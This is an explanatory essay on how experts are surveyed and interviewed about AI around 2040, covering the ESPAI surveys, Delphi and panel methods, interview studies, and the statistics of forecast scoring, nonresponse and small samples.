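# Expert Predictions of AI Around 2040: What Systematic Interviews and Surveys Can and Cannot Tell Us

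## How experts are asked about AI in 2040

Expert elicitation is any systematic procedure for obtaining judgements, often probabilities, from people with relevant knowledge. Nuclear engineers and volcanologists rely on it where measurements are scarce, and researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence for half a century. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reviews surveys published as early as 1973, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists nine conducted between 2009 and 2019. Researchers repeatedly ask experts when machines will be able to do the work that people do, and how likely it is that the result will be a catastrophe. Many answers to the first question fall within a few years of 2040.

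### Five ways of asking

In a mass questionnaire, the organisers pick people by a fixed rule, send them all a short form and publish the totals. The best-known example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 among authors at leading AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers test the wording on people who talk aloud as they answer, then put most questions to only a random fraction of the real respondents so that the survey can include more questions. Once the form has gone out, nobody can ask respondents what they meant. If a respondent reads "task" in a sense the organisers didn't intend, her answer is still counted in the totals.

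A semi-structured interview follows a fixed list of questions but lets the interviewer pursue the answers. According to the methods primer *How to use and assess qualitative research methods*, interviewers usually revise the list during the first few conversations and may skip some questions. This makes it hard to interpret counts of how many people expressed a view. If six of 25 researchers bring up regulation, the other 19 may disagree with them or may never have reached the topic. Recruitment is also more personal than for a questionnaire. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the interviewers invited 182 people and spoke to 25, whom they found through literature searches, conference workshops, their own contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. They sought a variety of views, so their sample cannot show how common each view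 is in the field.

In open written canvassing, an organiser sends a broad question, such as what daily life with AI will be like in 2040, to a long list of prominent people instead of interviewing them. The organiser then publishes their replies, which are sometimes as long as essays. This method produces arguments and scenarios, and any percentages describe only the people who chose to reply.

A Delphi study asks the same people the same questions several times. In the first round, each expert answers alone, giving a rating or a probability and the reasons for it. The organisers then show everyone the group's answers and reasons without names, and each expert may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three such rounds with 272 experts and give two reasons for using this method. Anonymity reduces the influence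 of famous names and of the majority, so genuine disagreement is more likely to be expressed. Feedback also clears up disagreement that comes only from misunderstanding. For example, if one expert puts "severe harm" at 5% with deaths in mind and another puts it at 60% with financial losses in mind, reading each other's reasons will show them that they meant different things. But more rounds cannot supply facts that nobody on the panel has. Experts whose answers converge may be correcting their errors or may just be tired of arguing, and the final numbers can look the same in both cases.

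A standing forecasting panel surveys the same people over months or years, asking new questions and repeating some old ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts but are usually not specialists in the subject. When the organisers repeat a question and compare only those who answered both times, a shift in the results cannot come from a change of respondents, as it could with two separate questionnaires a year apart.

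### HLMI, FAOL and AGI

"Human-level AI" is too vague to forecast, so each study uses its own definition. ESPAI uses two. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts has kept that sentence since the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone has adopted them, and respondents should leave aside work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

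If an occupation is only a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the dates predicted for the two should nearly coincide. Grace and colleagues make this point but allow that respondents may see a looser connection, and there is a case for that view. A nurse takes blood, reads charts and calms relatives, but she also decides which of these to do next and notices when the plan has stopped making sense. A machine could beat her at each task in a separate trial and still be unable to run her shift. The question about tasks (HLMI) also tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, while the question about occupations (FAOL) does not. A researcher who fears a major war before 2060 therefore has to account for that risk only when answering the FAOL question.

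AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a looser term for a system that matches people across most cognitive work, and its definition changes from study to study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on one LEAP round, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote describes a stricter test, which requires top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

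Suppose that in 2038 a company sells a system that does all office work to this standard at three times the wages of the people it replaces, while no robot can yet wire a house. AGI in LEAP's main sense has arrived. HLMI has not, because the system cannot wire a house and costs more than the workers. FAOL has not arrived either, because electricians are still needed. Suppose instead that a laboratory could build cheap machines for every task but has put nothing on sale. HLMI is then feasible, but AGI in LEAP's main sense does not exist.

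Other studies use less demanding definitions. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, a 2017 survey, also used the name HLMI, but for machines that perform at least as well as a typical human. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition has no cost limit or list of occupations, so two respondents could disagree about whether the same product qualifies.

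### From answers to a date

There are two standard ways to ask when one of these events will happen. In the fixed-years form, respondents give the probability of HLMI within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities form, they give the number of years until that probability reaches set levels, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. Both forms ask for three points on the same curve of rising probability, but people's answers differ between them, and the fixed-years form tends to produce later dates.

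LEAP's AGI question has two parts. Panelists first give the probability that AGI will arrive before 2100, and then the year it will arrive if it does. The second answer is easy to misread as an unconditional forecast. Someone who answers 60% to the first part and gives a median year of 2050 in the second thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2050, because half of the 60% falls after that year.

The organisers then have to combine many answers into one. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five experts put the risk of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. The median would still be 5% if the most worried expert said 99%. The mean takes that expert's level of concern into account, but one or two people can pull it far from what most of the group thinks. With dates, an extreme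 answer can make the mean absurd. Answers of 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 3000 have a median of 2045 and a mean of 2236, and if anyone answers "never", the mean can't be calculated.

To get ESPAI's headline dates, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points, average the curves year by year, and take the year in which the average reaches 50%. This date is neither the median nor the mean of the respondents' individual dates. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2022 paper on a similar survey, found that the combined date varied somewhat with the method of combining. An averaged curve can also show uncertainty that no respondent has. If half of a group is certain that HLMI will come before 2040 and the other half is certain that it will not, the group's average probability of HLMI before 2040 is 50%.

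The year 2040 is prominent partly because surveys have produced median dates close to it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* records 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI in an earlier survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 2042 as the corresponding date from ESPAI's most recent round. The two figures come from different groups using different definitions, so they support each other less than they seem to. Organisers also choose 2040 as a horizon because it is a round number. LEAP's questions, for example, cover AI's impact on society by 2040 and what might block AGI until then. The year also falls within the period governments already plan for when they set a pension rule or order a power station in 2026, whether or not they have a view on AI.

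### Belief and outcome

An interview or survey might measure what experts believe, or it might measure what will happen. Researchers can check the first today by looking at who was invited, who answered, and whether respondents understood the questions as intended. But even a perfect census of AI researchers would not show whether their beliefs are right. Saeri and colleagues say that their own panel averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Expert beliefs can still matter in their own right. For example, if a politician claims that nobody in the field expects human-level machines this century, survey results can refute the claim now.

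Because no instrument measures AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute asks in LEAP whether more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under this method, called intersubjective resolution, the panel's later verdict settles the question. This gives the forecast an outcome, but that outcome is itself a belief, and the panel could agree too late or too early.

We need a score to judge whether experts are right about the world. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who says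 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster can get 0.25 without knowing anything about the events.

Overconfidence also worsens a forecaster's Brier score. If events of some kind occur with frequency q and the forecaster always says p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). When q is 0.7, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. A forecaster who says 90% averages 0.25, no better than one who always says 50%. For any q, the forecaster gets the best average by stating p = q, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

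Forecasters need calibration, but they also need discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Statisticians can split a Brier score into parts that measure these two qualities. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the usual methods assume repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and do not carry over easily to a mixture of topics and time spans. Sets of questions about AI usually mix both.

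Suppose an expert gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040. Her Brier score (lower is better) will be 0.36 if it arrives and 0.16 if it does not. Neither result would prove her wrong, because a single event can only refute a forecast of 0% or 100%. A rival who said 20% would score 0.64 or 0.04, so the outcome decides which of them scores better. Arrival would still be slight evidence for her view, since she gave it twice the probability he did, and it should double an onlooker's odds on her view over his.

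If an expert gives a 40% probability to each of a hundred separate events, the results are a useful test of her calibration. If she is well calibrated, usually between 30 and 50 of the events will occur, and a count of 65 would be strong evidence that she isn't. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) treats forecasting skill as consistently strong performance across many questions, because luck matters less as the number of questions grows. The events have to be different, since even ten thousand experts who all give a probability for HLMI by 2040 can be scored against only one outcome. Evidence about their reliability therefore has to come from questions that resolve sooner and from old forecasts whose dates have passed. That evidence bears on 2040 only if skill at those questions carries over to one that is fourteen years away.

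## The case for surveying thousands of AI researchers

A health ministry that pays for a future radiologist to enter medical school in 2026 is relying, perhaps without realizing it, on a guess about how well machines will read scans when she finishes training in the late 2030s. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts and has run every round of ESPAI, bases her case for surveys on guesses like this one. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that any decision to rush a technology or to regulate it carefully includes a guess about its benefits and harms. A government that dismisses expert forecasts as too uncertain still acts on a forecast of its own, usually an unwritten one. Grace would prefer to use a trustworthy quantitative model, but where none exists, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be making the decision.

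The arithmetic of averaging supports asking many experts rather than one. Suppose one expert gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 60%. If it arrives, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while their combined forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't arrive, they score 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.20, and the combined forecast scores 0.16. The combined forecast is better by 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two probabilities (their average squared distance from the mean). For any number of people, the averaged forecast's score equals the average individual score minus the variance. An official who adopts the average can therefore expect to do better than one who adopts a randomly chosen respondent's forecast, unless all the respondents agree.

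But this would be just as true of two thousand astrologers. Averaging cancels only the errors that respondents don't share, so it cannot show that AI researchers know more about 2040 than the official does. The "well-informed" part of Grace's claim needs separate evidence, which only the track record of such forecasts can provide.

Her other reason for running surveys doesn't depend on the forecasts being accurate. The survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about it causing a catastrophe. People have often assumed, she writes, that none of them do, and if that were true, the public would have good reason to relax.

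Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and asks readers to treat them as "rough estimates". She would often rather see people respond with urgent, more dedicated analysis than act on the exact figures. She also notes that respondents disagree so widely that each of them must be fairly inaccurate on average, though this leaves open how accurate their combined judgement is. If the health ministry took her advice, it would recognise that its plan assumes radiologists will still be needed and pay someone to study that assumption, rather than cut radiology places because a survey had produced a date in the 2040s.

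### From Müller and Bostrom to ESPAI

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did much to link the year 2040 to this debate. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports their survey of people at two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the most-cited authors in the field. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. The survey defined this as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is easier to achieve than what ESPAI means by the term. The choice of groups also mattered, because one of the conferences was about artificial general intelligence, and most people who attend such a meeting think the goal is attainable.

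For the first round of ESPAI, in 2016, Grace and colleagues selected respondents by a rule instead of choosing particular groups. They wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a similar survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in late 2019. Its respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do almost every task people do. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of Grace's 2016 respondents and found that their beliefs were similar to those of newly contacted researchers.

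Two largely different teams surveyed the same population three years apart and got forecasts within a year of each other. This is good evidence that both surveys measured a real opinion among conference authors. It also makes it harder to attribute the later shift in dates to one team's methods.

### How a round works

Since 2023, Grace's team has surveyed researchers who published in six venues: the leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR; two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI; and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team looks for a contact address for every author and writes to each one individually. This way, nobody has to decide who counts as an expert, and enthusiasts can't pass the survey around among their friends. The drawback is that all authors count equally, so a doctoral student with one co-authored paper has as much weight as the head of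 a laboratory.

The invitation is deliberately vague. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to open it. It linked to earlier surveys, but Grace says the linked pages don't emphasize extinction either. People who open the form can look at three pages before they have to answer anything, and only the third mentions human extinction. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any.

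To reach people with no particular interest in the subject, the team sends an advance announcement, an invitation and then many reminders, and pays respondents. Grace mentions $50 each for about 2,000 people, or roughly $100,000. In 2022, the reminders roughly doubled the response rate, from between 8% and 9% to about 17%. In response to a complaint that the team might skew its results to please funders, Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of what she raises specifically for the survey goes to respondents to reduce bias.

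Most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. A person who gets the fixed-years form of one question gets it for all the others that come in both forms, because switching would be confusing. In 2023, on average 96% of those who saw a normal question answered it. The most-skipped one, about the years until machines could do the job of an AI researcher, got answers from 90%. Readers have sometimes seen only a few hundred answers to a question in a survey of thousands and wrongly concluded that most people refused to answer it.

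Because the draw is random, the smaller group is an unbiased sample of all respondents, but its results are noisier. If half of a group holds some view, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way with all 2,778 respondents of 2023, and about 8 points for a question that went to only 5% of them, or about 139 people. A 5-point shift between rounds on such a question could easily be chance.

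Once the team has tested its questions, it changes them as little as possible. Almost all the questions in the 2023 round were the same as in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). This preserves mistakes as well as good wording. If the definition of HLMI led people to imagine something easier than Grace intended in 2016, it probably did so again in 2024. But a constant mistake distorts the trend less than it distorts any single date. If the wording makes every date ten years too early, the combined date in each round is also ten years too early, but the difference between rounds is correct.

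### Four dates for HLMI

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round, and Portfolio gives the year when the combined probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 50%.

| Round | Respondents | Venues | Even odds of HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | about 2060 | 38 |
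| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 | 18 |

For 2022, Portfolio gives 2059, while the comparison published with the 2023 results implies 2060. A one-year difference needn't mean anything, because fitting and combining the respondents' curves takes judgement, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Wording can make a far greater difference. In the 2024 round, the corresponding date for FAOL was 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI.

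The forecast time until HLMI fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024. Eight of those years are due to the passage of time, since a forecast that stayed at 2061 would also have come eight years closer. The other 19 reflect a change in what researchers believed or in who answered. Unlike LEAP, ESPAI draws a new sample for each survey, so readers have to work out which from the survey's design.

The largest shift, 13 years between 2022 and 2023, is also the hardest to interpret, because the survey expanded from two venues to six that year. The added authors could account for some of the change. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out in the roughly 13 months between the surveys, so it is plausible that researchers changed their minds. The 2024 result is easier to interpret because the venues stayed the same, and the date still came forward by five years. However, the response rate fell from about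 15% in 2023 to about 10% in 2024. If participation fell less among people who expect HLMI soon, the date would move earlier without anyone changing their mind.

The 2024 survey's forecast of 2042 is also older than its publication date suggests. AI Impacts fielded the survey in December 2024 but published it in September 2026, so respondents hadn't seen any system released in the 21 months before publication. The forecast had just moved by five years in about 14 months, so conference authors surveyed in late 2026 might give a date noticeably earlier or later than 2042, and the 2024 results can't show which.

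### What a 10% response allows

For the 2024 round, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio. It then removed replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. That is 8% of all the invitations, but this total includes the ones sent by mistake. If the mistaken invitees were as likely to reply as the others, about 15,300 of the addresses belonged to eligible authors, and about 10% of those authors replied.

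Suppose that half of the respondents hold some view, such as that HLMI is more likely than not by 2042. With a 10% response rate, they make up 5% of everyone the team invited. The views of the 90% who did not respond are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 5%, if none of them hold the view, to 95%, if all of them do. In general, if the response rate is r and the share among respondents is s, the share among everyone invited is between r × s and r × s + (1 − r). These limits are 1 − r apart, or 90 percentage points here, whatever the respondents said.

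A larger sample does not close this gap. The margin of error for 1,580 respondents is about 2.5 points either way, and it shrinks as the number of respondents grows, but it covers only the chance error in a random sample. If AI Impacts wrote to 200,000 researchers and 20,000 replied, the margin of error would fall below one point, but the worst-case range would still run from 5% to 95%.

Nonresponse could distort a combined date even more. If all the researchers who didn't respond gave HLMI no chance of ever arriving, the average probability among those invited could never rise above 10%, so there would be no year in which it reached 50%. If they were all certain that HLMI would arrive next year, the combined date would be next year.

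Neither extreme is plausible. For the true share to be 5%, everyone who holds the view must have replied, along with only one in 19 of those who don't. For it to be 30%, holders of the view must have replied at a rate of about 17% and everyone else at about 7%, making holders 2.3 times as likely to take part. These figures make the worry about bias specific enough to address with evidence. To defend the survey, Grace has to give reasons to think that opinion affected participation much less than this.

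Almost all large surveys of busy professionals have low response rates. Grace cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton in which the median response rate across 199 surveys was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10%. ESPAI's response rate is therefore ordinary. But the researchers who didn't respond may still hold different views from those who did, so a defence of the survey has to rest on what is known about the nonrespondents.

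### Evidence about those who did not answer

Grace's evidence mostly concerns the 2023 round, and it is strongest on people who start the survey but don't finish. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page. Grace also calculates how far missing answers could have shifted the median on the extinction questions, which was 5%. If the 5% who left were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the others skipped the question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%. The argument is sound, and it removes the concern that sceptics skewed the median by quitting when they saw the questions about catastrophe.

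People who never started the survey are a harder problem. They may have stayed away because they recognised the organisers, whose affiliations connect them with the AI safety community. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Some invitations had no logo. The combinations of logos she tried all drew similar responses. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation to get more replies. It would probably have revealed a large effect, but could have missed a small one.

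The opposite suspicion is that people devoted to AI safety were more likely to take part. Grace thinks they probably were, and reports that a few wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. But there can't have been many of them. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and some of those must have no connection to AI safety. Even if that entire 10.3% had given the highest answers in the survey, removing them would only lower the median to what is now about the 45th percentile.

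Her best check uses respondents at the other end of the same scale, who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little". The survey's examples of these answers were that they couldn't remember thinking about it or that it had come up in conversation a few times. These people are unlikely to have answered a fifteen-minute survey because they care about AI risk. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%, the same as for all respondents. If interest in AI risk had inflated the overall result, this group should have given lower estimates.

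Grace designed the check to answer critics of ESPAI, who had mostly accused it of exaggerating danger, and on that point it is convincing. It is weaker evidence that the 2042 date is representative, because a different selection effect could bias the date. The vague invitation hid the questions about risk but told researchers that the survey was about "the future of AI progress." A researcher who thinks that human-level machines are a fantasy, or that nobody can forecast them, could decide from that phrase not to respond. Her absence would make the combined date earlier, and a comparison of how much respondents had thought about social impacts might not reveal the bias.

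Demographic records provide information about non-respondents that doesn't depend on anyone's answers. In 2023, the team looked up available details for many people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and the women who did reply tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Since women made up only about a tenth of the researchers, their lower participation can't have changed the results much. If women's and men's answers to a question differed by 20 points, the missing women would shift the overall result by less than one point.

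Region was the other main difference. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI earlier than others and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. A proportionate sample would have produced a somewhat earlier date and more concern, so this bias is in the opposite direction from the one critics allege.

The numbers for women imply that men were about 1.6 times as likely to reply. If holding a particular opinion about AI changed the chance of replying by the same factor, a view held by half of the respondents would be held by between 39% and 61% of everyone invited. That range is far narrower than 5% to 95%, but a view held by most respondents could still be a minority view among those invited. Opinions about AI could also easily affect participation in a survey about AI more than sex does. Correcting for sex or region only helps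 if, within each group, the people who replied think like the people who didn't.

There is almost no direct evidence about why researchers don't respond. In 2024, Grace added a link where people could quickly explain why they were declining. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One expected a push to slow AI down, and the other expected present-day problems to get less attention. These twelve are themselves a tiny, self-selected sample. As Grace notes, even "don't have time" is ambiguous, since a more worried researcher might have found the time.

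She suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50. Suppose the team offered $500 to a few hundred researchers picked at random and half of them replied. The worst-case range for that group would shrink from 90 points to 50. It would be more useful to compare the group's combined date for HLMI with that of the researchers who got the ordinary offer. If the dates matched, the people persuaded by the extra money would have to think much like those who reply anyway. If the better-paid group's date were ten years later, the gap would show roughly how far to correct the main result. Until someone runs this experiment, it is reasonable to think that ESPAI's risk answers are little affected by worried researchers being more likely to reply, and to be less sure about its dates. The response rate also dropped in 2024, and checks made when one in seven researchers replied may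 not hold when only one in ten does.

### Researchers who are not on the list

Reminders, payments and vague wording can only affect the responses of people who were invited. The survey invites only researchers who have published at the six venues, and the 2024 round went to people who had published there in 2023. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think that researchers at frontier companies, the firms building the most capable systems, are probably under-represented because those companies have been publishing less and less at these venues.

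Their absence probably makes the dates later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at frontier laboratories. Twenty-five interviews can't establish the size of that difference across the whole field, but a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose that frontier staff make up 4% of ESPAI's respondents but should make up 10%, and that they put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 80%. Correcting their share would raise the combined probability for that year from 50% to about 52%. In the 2023 round, the combined probability rose by an average of about two points a year between 2027 and 2047. At that rate, the correction would make the 50% date about a year earlier.

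The missing company researchers are so few that their absence hardly affects how well the survey represents the field. Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would give company staff little weight. Yet some of them work with systems that the public won't see for months, and know what the latest training runs have achieved. If that knowledge helps predict AI around 2040, a survey that counts everyone equally dilutes it, even if everyone on the list replies.

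Other sources on frontier staff also have selection problems. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the nonprofit Palisade Research has recorded video interviews with 22 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and has published 12 of them. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts. It acknowledges that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. Nobody could estimate a median from these interviews. But speakers can explain what they have seen inside a company and why it changed their minds, which ESPAI has no good way to collect from the few company researchers who respond.

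## The case for long interviews with a few dozen researchers

Suppose two researchers each give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. The first expects companies to get there by training bigger versions of today's language models. The second thinks language models are a dead end and expects somebody to invent a better kind of system in the 2030s. If companies run out of good training data in 2028, the first should push her date back, but the second has no reason to change his. ESPAI would record the same answer from both, so a reader of the totals couldn't tell which forecast the shortage should change. People who favour long interviews argue that an expert's reasons are worth more than her number, because others can examine the reasons now. An official can find out whether training data is running short, for example, but has no way to check a probability for 2040.

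*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, that included a question about what the first human-level AI would look like. Seven answered, roughly, that it would resemble the language models of the time, such as GPT-4. But two of those seven thought the field should concentrate on this possibility however likely it was, because researchers can only study systems that already exist. Their answers were as much advice about priorities as forecasts, and a multiple-choice survey would have recorded them the same way as the other five. Respondents also often rejected the interviewer's definition of human-level AI and answered a question they liked better, which an interviewer can at least notice during a conversation.

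A good objection to long interviews is that people often form a belief first and find arguments for it when asked, so the reasons they give may have had little to do with how they reached their forecast. An interviewer can partly test this by asking what would change their mind. If a researcher cites recent progress but can't name any result that would change his forecast, recent progress probably isn't what convinced him.

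### From conversations to themes

Severin Field conducted the 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025. He found seven participants through literature searches, eight through conference workshops and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. He asked interviewees to suggest people who had thought deeply about the subject or might disagree with them. This method, called snowball sampling, can find dissenters who have never published their doubts.

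The question guide had 14 core questions for a 40 to 60 minute conversation, or three to four minutes each. They covered how AI might speed up AI research, what companies would do with systems that could, and what the risks and remedies were. After a prediction, Field often asked what evidence would change the participant's mind. Participant 1, a scientist at a frontier company, pointed to METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The participant assumed that this length would keep doubling about every four months and guessed that it would reach 40 hours after another five doublings. That would take 20 months and end in spring 2027, so this prediction can be checked much sooner than a survey answer of "2040".

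After the interviews, the researcher codes the transcripts by labelling passages and grouping the labels into themes. In inductive coding, the labels come from the transcripts rather than a list fixed in advance. For example, Participant 10 suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1,000,000 in salaries, so a company would gain more by using its best system than by selling access to it. Field grouped arguments like this under limited computing power and found them in ten transcripts. The other two reasons for expecting companies to keep such systems to themselves were the wish to keep a competitive advantage (12 transcripts) and worries about security (six).

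Two readers may label the same passage differently, so many teams have two people code the transcripts separately and then compare. Raw agreement overstates how reliable the coding is, because even random labels sometimes match. Suppose each coder marks 15 of 25 transcripts as "expects secrecy" and they agree on 21, or 84%. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.84 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.67. Field coded his themes alone, so no kappa can be calculated for them. He used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to assign the categories in the paper's charts, giving it one transcript at a time and asking for a category with supporting quotations. This makes the procedure easy to repeat, but the paper gives no figure for how often a human reader would have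 chosen the same category.

Interviewers traditionally stop when new conversations add no new themes, a point called saturation. They may reach it within a few dozen interviews because a common argument is unlikely to go unmentioned for that long. If a share p of a population would raise an argument, the chance that none of n randomly chosen people raises it is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 25 interviews, the chance of missing an argument that 10% of researchers would raise is about 7%. For an argument that only 2% would raise, it is 60%. Interviewers can also reach saturation too early if they find participants through referrals, because people who recommend each other often share the same arguments. Field's paper reports no stopping rule of this kind, and its sample consisted of the people who accepted his invitation.

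### What 25 researchers said about automating AI research

Seven participants worked at frontier companies and four had left them. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students. The remaining five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which systems first become very good at coding, then take over parts of research, and finally run whole research projects. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for machines. Two thought AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell which were good.

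Participants disagreed about whether this path leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace until the process no longer needs people. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear technical route to automating their own work. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth and more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to remove. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company scientist thought the change would be gradual.

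Interviewees also gave several explanations for the split. A former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had watched years of objections turn out to be false. A professor called scepticism part of academic culture, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked looking like a crackpot. Company staff acknowledged that believers tend to leave academia for the laboratories, while sceptics said that companies have investors to impress. Outsiders should move towards the company staff's view if those staff are optimistic because of what they have seen, but much less so if believers simply move to companies. Separating these two explanations would require recording researchers' views before they joined a company and again a year or two afterwards, which a single round of interviews can't do.

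Two headline counts in the abstract of *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* call for caution because the results don't fully support them. The first is that 20 of the 25 participants identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The results don't include this figure and say only that most participants saw serious risks. The second is that 17 of 25 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments. In the results, 20 participants gave a clear answer about whether companies would release such systems. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Even if all six count as expecting secrecy, the total is 16. Ten out of 20 is the safer figure because its categories are explicit.

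### How far 20 out of 25 can stretch

Suppose that the figure of 20 is right and that Field had picked his 25 participants at random from a large population of researchers. If the true share of that population holding the view is p, the shares found in samples of 25 vary around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/25). The Wilson interval, a common 95% range, includes every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed 80%. The standard deviation is 9.8 points at p = 61% and 5.7 points at p = 91%, so both values are just close enough to 80% to be included. The study would therefore be compatible with anything from about 61% to 91% of researchers holding the view.

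But Field didn't pick them at random, so even this range is too narrow. As with ESPAI's non-respondents, nobody knows what the 157 other people he invited think, so the share among all 182 could be anywhere from 11% to 97%. The invitation list also leaned towards people interested in the subject, because Field built it partly from papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and researchers who dismiss the idea have probably never written about it.

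One interview is enough to show that a view exists and why somebody holds it. In Field's study, a startup founder argued that companies can't stay secretive because they need to show investors growing revenue. Anyone who claims that all researchers expect secrecy has to address that argument, whether 2% or 60% of the field accepts it.

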